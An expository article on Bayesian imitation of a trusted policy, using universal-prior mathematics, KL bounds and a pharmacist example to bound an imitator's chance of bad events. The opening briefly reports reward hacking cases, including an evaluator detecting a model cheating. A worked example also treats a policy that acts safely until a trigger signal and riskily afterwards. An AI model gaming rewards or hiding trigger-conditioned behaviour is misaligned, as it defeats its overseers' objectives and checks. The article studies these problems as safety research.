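# Bayesian imitation of a trusted policy: conditioning a universal prior on a trusted history

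## Policies, histories and the universal prior

Bayesian imitation of a trusted policy is a proposal, from the mathematical theory of artificial agents, for getting a machine to act without giving it a goal to maximize. A statistical predictor with a very broad range of hypotheses uses a record of what some trusted people did in various situations to predict what they would do next, and the machine does that. The hope is that the machine will mostly avoid whatever those people reliably avoid, without anyone having to list those things. How far it will do so is a mathematical question, and the answer depends on a few definitions.

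The usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which designers give an agent a numerical reward and train it to collect as much as it can. The reward is a proxy for what the designers want, and a capable agent can find ways to score well that they would never have chosen. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects old and new cases. In one, a simulated boat sped in circles picking up power-ups instead of finishing its race. In another, OpenAI traced its models' unusual tendency to mention goblins to a reward model that was meant to encourage a "nerdy" persona but also gave higher scores to text with goblins in it. Those cases were harmless, but the problem persists in more capable models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any public model it had run on the same test setup. The studies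 Rogero reviews disagree about whether stronger models cheat more *often*, though their cheats do get more elaborate. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) attributes the problem to optimizing proxy objectives in general, rather than to particular training choices.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites a theoretical reason to expect this, a result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. When resources are limited, optimizing for only some of the things people care about can, in plausible settings, lead to outcomes that are arbitrarily bad once the omitted things are counted. If that is right, near-maximal reward is a warning sign. A machine that only predicts what a careful person would do, and then does it, has no reward to exploit.

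In the early 1960s, Ray Solomonoff worked out how to predict a sequence by averaging over all the computer programs that might be producing it, giving shorter programs more weight. Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action. His agent AIXI, the subject of *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, maximizes reward in an unknown environment and assumes only that the environment is computable. From 2020 on, Michael Cohen, Hutter and several co-authors used the same mathematics to constrain such agents. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) gives a reward-maximizing agent a mentor to defer to. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) drops the reward and studies imitation alone. The 2024 paper combines reward maximization and imitation in an agent that maximizes reward but has to stay close to an imitator.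 *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) returns to mentors.

### Actions, histories and events

We can model a pharmacist's night shift as a sequence of time steps. At each step, the pharmacist takes an *action* and then receives an *observation*. The possible actions are to fill a prescription, to phone the doctor who wrote it, or to refuse it. The observation is whatever comes back, such as the doctor's answer or the next prescription. A *history*, written h, is the whole sequence of actions and observations so far, a₁o₁a₂o₂… For example, "phones; the doctor confirms the dose; fills; a new prescription arrives" is a history of two steps.

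A *policy* is a rule that gives, for every history, a probability to each possible next action. Given a dose above the legal limit, the pharmacist might phone with probability 0.9, refuse with probability 0.1 and never fill the prescription. The probabilities can depend on the whole history, so a pharmacist who grows suspicious of one doctor after a third odd prescription is still following a single policy. The *trusted policy*, τ, is the one people rely on to avoid certain bad outcomes.

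The *environment* supplies the other half. Given the history and the latest action, it assigns a probability to each observation, for instance 0.7 that the doctor picks up the phone. Multiplying the policy's probabilities and the environment's probabilities along a history gives the probability of that history:

P(a₁o₁…aₜoₜ) = π(a₁) · μ(o₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁o₁) · μ(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) · …

with π for the policy and μ for the environment. Nothing in this setup ever restarts. Earlier formal work on imitation, as Cohen, Hutter and Nanda describe it, had assumed environments that do, as if a driver got a new car after every crash. For a theory of avoiding harm that is an awkward assumption, because some of the harms that matter most happen once.

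An *event* is a set of histories. The event "the pharmacist has just filled a prescription above the limit without phoning" is the set of all histories of which that statement is true. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues give the example of all the histories after which the next action will probably send an email to the White House. An event happens at a given step if the history at that step belongs to the set. A *bad event*, B, is one whose members count as the harm to avoid. A theorem about B can cover harms that the designers cannot specify, because the set exists whether or not anyone could write out its definition or would notice the harm at the time.

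### Averaging over hypotheses

The predictor starts without knowing τ. What it has is a countable set M of hypotheses, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, perhaps without end. Each hypothesis ν is a complete candidate policy, with a probability for every action after every history. Each also has a prior weight w(ν) above zero, and the weights add up to one. Once a history h is in, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

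w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(h) / Σ w(ν′) · ν′(h)

The sum runs over all hypotheses ν′ in M, and ν(h) is the product of the probabilities that ν gave to the actions in h, each one conditional on what came before it. The observations do not count for or against a hypothesis, because an imitator has to model the pharmacist and can leave the doctors alone. The prediction for the next action x is then the weighted average

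ξ(x | h) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(x | h)

which is the *Bayes mixture*, ξ. (With a second set of weights, scored on the observations, the same formula predicts the environment. An agent that plans ahead needs both.)

Suppose there are only two hypotheses about prescriptions above the limit. The first is that the pharmacist always phones, and the second is that the pharmacist phones half the time and refuses the other half. Each starts with weight 1/2. Three such prescriptions arrive and the pharmacist phones each time. The first hypothesis gave that run probability 1 and the second gave it 1/8, so the weights become 8/9 and 1/9. The mixture now gives phoning a probability of 8/9 + 1/18 = 17/18 and refusing a probability of 1/18. A single refusal would permanently reduce the first hypothesis's weight to zero. Even if the pharmacist never refuses, the mixture always keeps some probability on refusing.

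Since the mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, it cannot give a history less probability than any one hypothesis contributes:

ξ(h) ≥ w(ν) · ν(h)

*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) calls this *dominance* and describes it as the mixture's most important property. In the example, the mixture gave the three phone calls a prior probability of 9/16, just above the 1/2 that the first hypothesis alone guarantees.

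### A prior over all programs

We still have to choose which hypotheses to include and how to weight them. Solomonoff proposed including every computable hypothesis and giving simpler ones more weight. The measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given object in some fixed programming language. A string of a million ones has a very short program, while the results of a million coin flips almost certainly have none much shorter than the list itself. The measure extends to functions, through the shortest program that computes them, and to sets, through the shortest program that outputs 1 for members and 0 for everything else. Events are sets, so they have complexities too. "Fills above the limit without phoning" is a fairly simple event if the limits are in the record, but "does something the patient's family will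 later regret" presumably is not.

The *universal prior* gives a hypothesis whose program is n bits long a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ. For the weights to have a finite total, no program in the language can be the beginning of another. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. Data can offset this difference. If "always phones" took ten more bits to write than "phones half the time", ten phone calls in a row would make their weights equal.

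Switching from one universal language to another changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between them, but the constant can be large. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) shows how this can affect predictions from short records. After a run of zeros, the natural prediction is another zero. Yet on some universal machines "some zeros, then ones" has a shorter program than "all zeros", and some priors built on such machines predict a one. The predictions of different priors converge as data accumulate, but Hutter grants that they can be arbitrary for records shorter than a typical translator.

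A second complication is that some programs never finish. After a certain history, a hypothesis might output "phone" with probability 0.6, output "refuse" with probability 0.3, and run forever with probability 0.1. No general method can filter out all such programs, so the theory includes them and uses *semi-distributions*, in which the probabilities may add up to less than one. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues treat the shortfall as the probability that there is no next symbol. For a machine that acts, this means that it produces no action, and its designers can decide what happens then, such as having it ask a human.

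The last and most serious complication is that no program can compute the universal mixture. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, give a short proof, presented here for sequences of zeros and ones. Suppose some program did compute the mixture. Then another program could use it at each step to output 0 whenever the mixture gave 1 a probability above one half, and 1 otherwise. The mixture would give each symbol of the resulting sequence a probability of at most one half, and so would give the first t symbols a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ. But because a program generates the sequence, one of the hypotheses in the mixture predicts it perfectly, and that hypothesis has some fixed weight w. By dominance, the mixture must give the first t symbols a probability of at least w for every t, which is a contradiction because 2⁻ᵗ falls below w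 when t is large enough.

Computers can only approximate the universal mixture. As they run more programs for longer, their estimates approach the true value, but no one can tell at any point how close they are. Neth adds that computable approximations, unlike the ideal priors, do not always converge with one another. Theorems about the universal mixture are therefore about an ideal. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues defend this ideal as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They argue that if something goes wrong even there, one should be wary of the same thing in real systems as they become more careful and open-minded. That seems a fair argument for taking the ideal's failures seriously, but favourable results about the ideal need a further argument before they apply to any approximation.

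### How far apart two policies are

To say how good an imitation is, one needs a measure of the difference between two policies. The standard one in this literature is the *KL divergence*, the expected log ratio of two distributions' probabilities, averaged under the first:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) )

KL(p‖q) measures how much evidence, on average, one observation gives for p over q when p is the source. It is not symmetric. Suppose τ always phones about a prescription above the limit, while an imitator phones with probability 0.99 and fills it with probability 0.01. Then KL(τ‖imitator) is ln(1/0.99), about 0.01, but KL(imitator‖τ) is infinite, because the imitator sometimes fills a prescription that τ would never fill. An observer would need to see hundreds of such prescriptions to be confident that they were watching the real pharmacist, but would identify the imitator with certainty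 at the first wrongly filled one. When an imitator learns from τ's recorded actions, we can expect KL(τ‖imitator) to become small, but not necessarily KL(imitator‖τ).

### Whether the trusted policy is among the hypotheses

Dominance is useful only for hypotheses in the set. *Realizability* is the assumption that τ is in the set and so has a positive prior weight, w(τ). Cohen, Hutter and Nanda present it as their only assumption about the demonstrator, their name for the trusted policy when the learner can ask it for more actions.

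The assumption looks mild for a universal class. Hutter points out that the computable distributions include all of today's valid physical theories, and if physics is computable, a pharmacist presumably is too. Cohen and Hutter make the parallel assumption about the agent's environment and call it innocuous for a class this large. It is still an assumption, and the basic theorem on universal prediction, as stated in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), guarantees accurate forecasts only if the data come from a computable distribution.

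The argument from physics is also missing a step. A real pharmacist may react to something that never enters the record, such as a slurred voice on the telephone, but the hypotheses predict actions from the record alone. The pharmacist's behaviour must therefore be computable when averaged over everything the record leaves out. It very likely is, but nobody has checked, and it is hard to see how anybody could. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest restricting the hypotheses to programs that run in linear time, which makes their imitator computable. This requires a stronger assumption, because it is less clear that human judgement falls within the restricted class.

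A positive weight can still be very small. If the shortest program for the pharmacist's policy is a million bits long, w(τ) is about 2 to the power of minus one million, and the record has to supply the evidence that raises it.

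## How conditioning on trusted actions produces an imitator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues suppose that a trusted policy, such as a set of randomly sampled people, chose the first k actions in the record. They condition the Bayes mixture ξ on a history that begins with those actions and call the result a *Bayesian imitation* of the trusted policy. The mixture is the same predictor as before, but it becomes an imitator when a machine samples its next action from the prediction and carries it out.

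### From the prior to the next action

Let us return to the pharmacist and look only at prescriptions above the legal limit. Phoning the doctor is the safe action, and filling the prescription without phoning is the risky one. Suppose there are three hypotheses:

- **A**, with prior weight 0.5: the pharmacist always acts safely.
- **B**, with prior weight 0.3: the pharmacist takes the risky action 10% of the time, at random.
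- **C**, with prior weight 0.2: the pharmacist acts safely until a certain notice, the *signal*, appears on the pharmacy's screen, and riskily ever after.

The trusted history contains twenty of these prescriptions. The pharmacist phoned every time, and the signal never appeared. A and C gave each of those actions probability 1, so they gave the whole record probability 1. B gave each action probability 0.9, so it gave the record probability 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 0.12. Multiplying these probabilities by the prior weights gives 0.5 for A, 0.036 for B and 0.2 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 0.736, gives posterior weights of about 0.68, 0.05 and 0.27.

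To predict the next action, we average the three hypotheses' probabilities using these weights. If the signal has still not appeared, only B allows a risky action, so the probability of a risky action is 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.5%. The imitator then draws an action at random according to the predicted probabilities. It samples because the pharmacist's choices may be partly random, in which case always taking the most probable action would make the imitator more predictable than the pharmacist.

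If the signal has just appeared, C now gives the risky action probability 1, and the mixture gives it about 28%.

| Safe actions in the record | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Chance of a risky action, no signal | Chance of a risky action, signal just appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3% | 23% |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.5% | 28% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.00001 | 0.29 | 0.0001% | 29% |

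More data of the same kind soon removes B, but the ratio of C to A stays at its prior value of 0.4 however long the record gets, because A and C make identical predictions until the signal appears. The last column shows that a longer record of safe behaviour makes the imitator slightly more likely to act riskily at the signal, because B mostly acts safely there and part of the weight it loses goes to C. Only a trusted action taken after the signal could separate A from C.

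### One policy, drawn by chance

From step 21 onwards, the imitator chooses the actions, and they enter the history. Under Bayes' rule in its usual form, they update the weights just as the pharmacist's actions do. Suppose the signal appears just before step 21. With probability 0.28, the imitator fills the prescription without phoning. That action is impossible under A, so A's weight falls to zero and C's rises to 0.98. The next action will then almost certainly be risky too. With probability 0.72, the imitator phones instead, which rules out C and lowers the chance of a risky action at the next step to 0.6%.

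So the first action after the signal largely settles what the imitator does from then on. There is an exact version of this. Write h₀ for the trusted history, a₁, a₂, … for the actions the imitator takes afterwards, and h₁, h₂, … for the history as it grows. Then

ξ(a₁ | h₀) · ξ(a₂ | h₁) · ξ(a₃ | h₂) · … = Σ w(ν | h₀) · ν(a₁ | h₀) · ν(a₂ | h₁) · ν(a₃ | h₂) · …

Each factor on the left is the mixture's probability for the actions in a longer history divided by its probability for those in a shorter one. When we multiply the factors, everything cancels except the first denominator and the last numerator, which leaves the sum on the right. That sum is the probability of the same actions if we draw one policy from the posterior at the end of the trusted history and follow it from then on. An imitator that keeps sampling and updating on its own actions is therefore exactly as likely to produce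 any sequence of actions as one that makes a single draw at the start.

Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, relies on the same cancellation for mixtures of environments, and notes that reusing the prior weights at every step would generally give a different model. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, trace the statistical idea to a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. In their example, ten measurements of an unknown mean gave an estimate of 1.84. They then had the model generate a thousand more measurements from its own predictions, updating after each one, and repeated this many times. Each run's estimate settled on a different value, and the spread of these values closely matched the uncertainty in the original estimate.

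The imitator's actions contain no information about the pharmacist, just as those simulated measurements contained none about the real mean. Averaged over the two possible actions at step 21, C's weight is 0.28 × 0.98 + 0.72 × 0 ≈ 0.27, the same as before that step. In any single run, the imitator ends up nearly certain of one hypothesis, but it reaches that certainty by chance.

### Whose actions count as evidence

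Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use a different updating rule. Their history records who chose each action, and the product in Bayes' rule includes only the steps where the demonstrator chose. In the pharmacist example, the weights would stay at 0.68, 0.05 and 0.27 until the pharmacist acted again.

An imitator that kept sampling from this frozen mixture would in effect draw a new policy at every step. After the signal, it would have a 28% risk of acting unsafely at each step and about a 4% chance of acting safely ten times in a row. The imitator that updates on its own actions has about a 70% chance, because nearly all of its risk comes from the first draw. On its own, the rule would make a plain imitator worse at avoiding harm. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda combine it with a cautious way of choosing actions and with requests for help, so that steps where the hypotheses disagree are also likely to bring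 new evidence.

An imitator has good reason to leave its own actions out of the history it conditions on when the demonstrator knows something it does not. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The record shows which box the expert opened each time and that it held a prize, but not what the expert knew. A predictor that has learned from this record will correctly give each box a probability of one half as the expert's next choice and, once the expert has opened box 1, will correctly predict a prize with certainty.

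Now let the predictor do the choosing. It picks box 1 at random, processes that choice as if the expert had made it, and again predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*: the system mistakes its own action for evidence about the world. Their remedy is to treat such an action as an *intervention*, written do(a), meaning that something other than the expert's knowledge determined it. If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the observation that follows, the two ways of updating are

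P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have chosen a. The system can still learn from the results of its action, but it no longer treats the action itself as evidence about θ.

The difference grows over repeated choices. Ortega and colleagues also model a slot machine with five arms, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator that does not know which arm is best pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The loss should lower its probability that arm 3 is the best from 20% to about 8%. If it also counts its own pull as evidence, the probability rises to 33%, because an expert would be six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it were the best, while a loss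 is only three times as likely if it is not. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. In one run, the imitator that conditioned on its own pulls chose the same bad arm nineteen times. In all three runs where the imitator treated its pulls as interventions, it explored more widely and then mostly settled on the best arm.

Nothing like this can happen with A, B and C. They are hypotheses about the pharmacist alone and use only what is in the record, so learning which one the imitator is following reveals nothing about doctors or prescriptions. Ortega and colleagues grant that conditioning on one's own actions does no harm if no hidden factor links the expert's actions to the observations, and they expect little harm if the observations soon reveal such a factor.

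Real demonstrators, however, often know more than the record shows. Suppose one doctor in ten is drunk, and the pharmacist can hear this on the phone and fills only the prescriptions that sober doctors confirm. The record contains the doctors' words but not their voices. The best prediction from such a record is that the pharmacist fills nine confirmed prescriptions in ten, and an imitator that had learned this perfectly would also fill nine in ten for the drunk doctors. Self-delusion could then make matters worse. The real pharmacist fills a prescription only if the doctor is sober, so when one prescription in the record is filled, a second from the same call usually is too. The imitator would follow that pattern after filling the first one blindly, and so would usually fill the second even if the doctor was drunk.

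Leaving the imitator's actions out of the weights would not solve this, because the pattern is already part of a single, correct description of the recorded behaviour. Ortega and colleagues point out that one has to know the causal structure, including the hidden factor, to work out what an intervention implies. This limits what a trusted history can guarantee, since the imitator can do things the pharmacist never would even if the pharmacist deserves complete trust and the record is accurate.

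*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) shows that a model can sometimes detect that it lacks information the experts have. The paper uses a simulated frozen lake, part of which is unsafe to cross. The experts always know where the unsafe patch is, but the model can see it only half the time, so plain imitation would teach the model to cross at random. Instead, the model, an 85-million-parameter transformer, learned to predict pairs of demonstrations with the same unsafe patch. If seeing one expert's route helps to predict the other's, the experts must know something that the model does not. With a correction based on this, the model avoided unsafe crossings and still took the shortcut when it could see the patch.

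Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy that requires the expert to be available. The learner predicts the expert's action, then takes its own. The expert reveals what they would have done in that position, and the learner's score depends on the probability it assigned to that action. Ortega and colleagues call the problem open when the learner has only a fixed set of demonstrations. Once the learner departs from the recorded actions, nobody knows what the same expert, with the same private knowledge, would have done next. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) suggests combining the two kinds of data. A model can first learn the rules of a game or the grammar of a language from plentiful recordings, and a smaller amount of further training on the correct distribution can then remove its delusions.

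*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) uses a universal mixture in which the agent's own actions never change the programs' weights, whereas actions it watches someone else take count as evidence like any other observation. Ortega considers two programs that predict the same responses from the world but recommend different actions. If the agent's own actions counted as evidence, the weights would shift towards whichever program happened to predict them, although the agent had learned nothing new.

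This seems right as a point about knowledge. When the imitator phones the doctor after the signal, nobody has learned anything about the pharmacist, and C has not become less plausible. But the drift is zero on average if the imitator samples from its own mixture, and it also keeps the imitator from drawing a fresh policy at every step, as Ortega's agent does. Whether an imitator should count its own actions therefore depends on whether hidden information or repeated draws are the greater danger.

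*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* argues that an agent can also treat its own actions as evidence about the world, because it can learn something about similar agents from them. If a chain of pharmacies ran the same imitator in every branch, one copy's decision would be good evidence of what the other copies were doing. Such inferences are sound only if the hypotheses include the true universe with the agent inside it, a condition that an imitator does not meet if its hypotheses cover only the pharmacist. The paper meets it using *reflective oracles*, a mathematical device that lets idealized agents reason about others as powerful as themselves.

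### Mixtures over policies and over whole sequences

In the pharmacist example, each hypothesis is a policy, and the weights depend only on actions. Each hypothesis could instead generate the entire sequence, including observations. A mixture of such hypotheses, called a *joint mixture*, updates its weights on every symbol, so observations can change its predictions about actions.

Suppose a joint mixture contains just two hypotheses. One combines A with a world in which the signal never appears, and the other combines C with a world in which it appears at one step in ten. When the signal appears, the first hypothesis's weight drops to zero and the imitator is certain to act riskily, although the pharmacist has done nothing that counts against A. A richer mixture would soften the effect by also pairing A with other worlds, but observations would still shift weight between policies.

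Cohen, Bengio and colleagues avoid this by keeping the weights for actions separate from the weights for observations. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) also uses one mixture over policies and another over environments, but its agent, Self-AIXI, does update the policy mixture on its own actions. Those are the right data for Self-AIXI because it has to predict its own policy.

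Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that a joint universal mixture can fail at a very easy prediction task. In their simplest environment, the agent's action is 0 or 1 and the observation repeats it. For some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that the joint mixture assigns to all the correct observations so far tends to zero. An ordinary mixture over environments cannot fail this way, because it includes the hypothesis "repeats the action" with some fixed weight, and by dominance the probability of the correct observations never falls below that weight. In a joint mixture, the weights also depend on how well each hypothesis predicted the *actions*, so a hypothesis that is always right about the observations can still lose weight to others.

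Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that the result has limits. They choose the troublesome sequence of actions as an adversary would, and no program could generate it. They do not know whether an agent that planned with the joint mixture would ever produce such a sequence. The failure also depends on programs that never finish. If the mixture's probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment. So in the copying example, almost all the missing probability is on there being no next symbol, rather than on the wrong observation. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that rescaling works as well in environments with some randomness, but the question is open.

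For an imitator the roles are reversed, since it has to learn the demonstrator's actions and the observations come from outside. The underlying theorem is about alternate symbols in a sequence, so it should apply equally to a demonstrator who repeats the last observation. An awkward sequence of observations is harder to dismiss here, because Cohen, Hutter and Nanda assume nothing about the environment. A mixture over policies needs no assumption about the environment, because its dominance holds for every sequence of observations. The error bounds for imitators depend on this.

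Suwandi notes that the issue matters for models that learn from whole transcripts, such as language models. Learning to predict both sides of an interaction is not enough to make a model approximate a mixture over environments well. The problem comes from how the weights are updated, so the joint hypotheses can stay. Wyeth and Hutter describe another mixture that keeps them but updates their weights only on observations, as Ortega's does, and show that it dominates the ordinary mixture over environments. An imitator needs the reverse, with weights that depend only on actions.

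## What the plain imitator guarantees about bad outcomes

A plain imitator samples its actions from the Bayes mixture and never asks for help. Its guarantees all start from dominance, applied to the trusted policy:

ξ(h) ≥ w(τ) · τ(h)

Both τ(h) and ξ(h) count only the actions in the history h, so the inequality holds whatever the observations are.

### The total prediction error

Suppose for now that the pharmacist does all the acting and the mixture only predicts. Rearranging the inequality and taking logarithms gives

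ln( τ(h) / ξ(h) ) ≤ ln( 1 / w(τ) )

Both τ(h) and ξ(h) are products with one factor per step, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per step. If we average over the pharmacist's choices, each term becomes the KL divergence between the pharmacist's probabilities for the next action and the mixture's. Writing KLₜ for KL(τ‖ξ) at step t, we get

E[ KL₁ + KL₂ + KL₃ + … ] ≤ ln( 1 / w(τ) )

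The right-hand side does not depend on the number of steps, so the total stays below this limit even over an infinite future. Under the universal prior, w(τ) is about 2^(−K(τ)), so the limit is about K(τ) bits, or 0.69 · K(τ) *nats* (the unit used with natural logarithms).

In the signal example, the pharmacist who always acts safely has a prior weight of 0.5, so the limit is 0.69 nats for the whole future. The twenty phone calls in the record use up 0.31 of that and leave 0.39. If the signal then appears and the pharmacist phones, that step uses another 0.32, because the mixture had given phoning a probability of 72%.

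If the pharmacist never acts at random, the probabilities that the mixture gives to wrong actions add up to at most ln(1/w(τ)), because 1 − p is at most ln(1/p) for any probability p. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the standard version for bit sequences, which is that if a program of k bits generates the sequence, the universal prior's errors add up to at most k · ln 2, plus a constant. For random sequences, they cite a 1978 result of Solomonoff's that limits the expected sum of the *squared* differences between the predicted and true probabilities to about half that size.

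Cohen, Hutter and Nanda note that error bounds tend to be of order ln(1/w(τ)) for a full Bayes mixture, which averages over hypotheses, and of order 1/w(τ) for a predictor that follows only the most probable hypothesis. For a 20-bit policy, with w(τ) = 2^-20, these are about 14 and about a million.

Even the smaller figure can be too large to be useful. For a pharmacist whose shortest program is a million bits long, the limit is about 693,000 wrong predictions. At 200 prescriptions a day, every prediction could be wrong for more than nine years without exceeding it. How quickly the mixture actually learns depends on how the rival hypotheses differ from the truth. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda compare two cases. If half the hypotheses confidently predict one action and half another, a single step nearly doubles the true policy's weight. If one rival disagrees with the truth at step 1, another at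 step 2 and so on, the true policy's weight rises slowly as the rivals drop out one by one.

### When nobody can predict the observations

A pharmacist may follow simple rules even though no rule describes which prescriptions arrive. Solomonoff's original theorem does not cover this case, because it requires the whole sequence to come from a computable distribution. *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) studies a sequence in which the odd bits are arbitrary and each even bit repeats the odd bit before it. A child would soon learn to predict the even bits, but whether the universal prior would do so had been an open question for six years.

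Lattimore and colleagues prove that the prior's probability for the correct even bit tends to one, as long as its probabilities for the next bit are rescaled to add up to one. The same is true for any computable rule that predicts some of the bits and is always right when it does. Without rescaling, the prior can fail even on the copying rule, because for some choices of the odd bits it keeps assigning a large probability to the sequence ending. The paper leaves open how fast the errors shrink and what happens if the pattern involves chance.

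Bauwens and Kuznetsov have settled much of the question of how fast the errors shrink. For some sequences, the errors on the patterned bits sum to infinity, even if the correct bit is always 0. The sum may grow very slowly, since the lower bound after N steps grows like log N / log log N, which is only about 5 after a million steps, up to a constant factor. If each error is raised to any fixed power above one, the sum is finite. The known upper bound on that finite sum grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program in general, but only polynomially when the pattern is a yes-or-no rule applied to each input within a fixed time limit.

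These results apply to a universal prior that predicts everything, including observations. A mixture over policies takes the observations as given, so the bound of ln(1/w(τ)) still holds. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove the matching result for *online* probabilities, which are conditional on the inputs rather than predictions of them.

The difference is greatest for statements about the whole future. Suppose every even bit so far has been 0, and take the product of the probabilities that the ordinary universal prior assigns to each later even bit being 0. For some choices of the odd bits, this product is zero, even though the probability of an error at the next even bit tends to zero. In a mixture over policies, the corresponding product is at least the true policy's current weight, because of dominance. Bauwens and Kuznetsov add that no program can generate these odd bits, and that any computable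 random process has zero probability of producing them. They are therefore unlikely to occur by accident, but a guarantee for all observations has to allow for them.

### From predictions to bad events

When the imitator starts to act, the direction of the KL divergence matters. The limit applies to KL(τ‖ξ), and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues warn that a small KL(τ‖ξ) is typically all we can expect from training an imitator. The imitator will rarely rule out what the pharmacist does, but it may do something the pharmacist never would. The history is then one that the pharmacist would never have produced, and the limit on total error does not cover what the imitator does from there.

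Some protection remains. An imitator that updates on its own actions behaves as if it had drawn one policy from the posterior at the end of the trusted history and followed it from then on. Let w be the trusted policy's weight at that point. With probability w, the imitator draws τ, and the bad event B is then as likely as it would be under τ. With probability 1 − w, it draws some other policy, under which B might be certain. So

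P(B) ≤ w · τ(B) + (1 − w)

where τ(B) is the probability of B if the pharmacist had carried on. This *event bound* holds for any event and any length of time. The environment can be anything that responds to an action in the same way whoever takes it, a property that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call *fairness*. A pharmacist who can hear that a doctor is drunk breaks this condition. Filling a prescription is then safer when the pharmacist chooses to do it than when the imitator does. The bound also depends on the single draw. If the imitator left its own actions out of the weights, it would in effect draw a new policy at each step, and over n steps we would have to replace w by w to the power of n.

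In the signal example, w is 0.68 after twenty phone calls. The safe pharmacist never takes the risky action, so the event bound on the probability that the imitator ever takes it is 32%. If the signal is sure to appear and prescriptions above the limit keep arriving, the true probability is also 32%, because both of the other hypotheses eventually lead to a risky action. The bound therefore can't be improved without further assumptions.

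Unfortunately, the bound is weakest for the events that people most want to prevent. Suppose a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance under the pharmacist and w is 0.99. The bound is then just over 1%, which is ten million times higher. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda argue that a jump of this kind should worry us much more than a rise from 1% to 2%. People keep truly devastating events below a 1% chance, and when someone makes an outcome extremely unlikely there may be a very good reason for it. To get the plain imitator's bound down to a few in a billion, we would need w to be within a few billionths of one. (An imitator that asks for help can do better.)

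The true risk may be much lower than the bound, since many of the other hypotheses may avoid B as well. The exact probability is

P(B) = Σ w(ν | h₀) · ν(B)

where h₀ is the trusted history. This is the average risk over all the hypotheses, and it can be small even if τ itself has little weight. Under the universal prior, many different programs compute exactly the pharmacist's policy, and many more differ from it only in harmless ways, such as how they greet the doctor. What we need is for the *dangerous* hypotheses to have little weight between them.

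The trusted history cannot always bring w close to one. In the signal example, w never rises above 0.71, however many phone calls the record contains. In general, w approaches one only if the record eventually contradicts nearly all of the rivals, and it cannot contradict a rival that agrees with τ about everything in it.

### Imitation in environments that restart

In earlier work recounted by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied imitation in tasks that start afresh after T steps. The imitator is trained on a demonstrator's actions and errs with probability ε per step in the situations that the demonstrator gets into. An early mistake can take it into situations that the demonstrator never met, where it may err at every remaining step. The first mistake can come at any of T steps and lead to as many as T mistakes in total, so the expected number of mistakes can be as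 high as about T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

Ross and Bagnell also found a training method that reduces the bound to Tε in environments where the imitator can more or less recover from its mistakes. A year later, Ross and colleagues removed the need for recovery by using a learner whose average error falls over time even when the situations it faces keep changing. All of this work assumes that the imitator can practise repeatedly in identical copies of the environment. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda give the example of a sales representative who deals with software clients by email. An imitator cannot restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation could anticipate everything clients might need.

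For one long history that never restarts, T²ε soon becomes useless, because once T exceeds 1/ε the bound holds even if every action is wrong. The event bound does not grow with time. If the pharmacist never acts at random, the probability that the Bayesian imitator *ever* departs from what the pharmacist would do is at most 1 − w, because all of the risk lies in the single draw. But designers can estimate ε by testing the imitator on actions it has not seen, while nobody can compute w under the universal prior. A restart also limits the harm from a single failure.

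### Merging of opinions

In the signal example, w stops at 0.71, so the event bound never falls below 29%. The true risk can still fall to zero as the trusted history grows. This follows from a theorem in David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's 1962 paper, *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information*.

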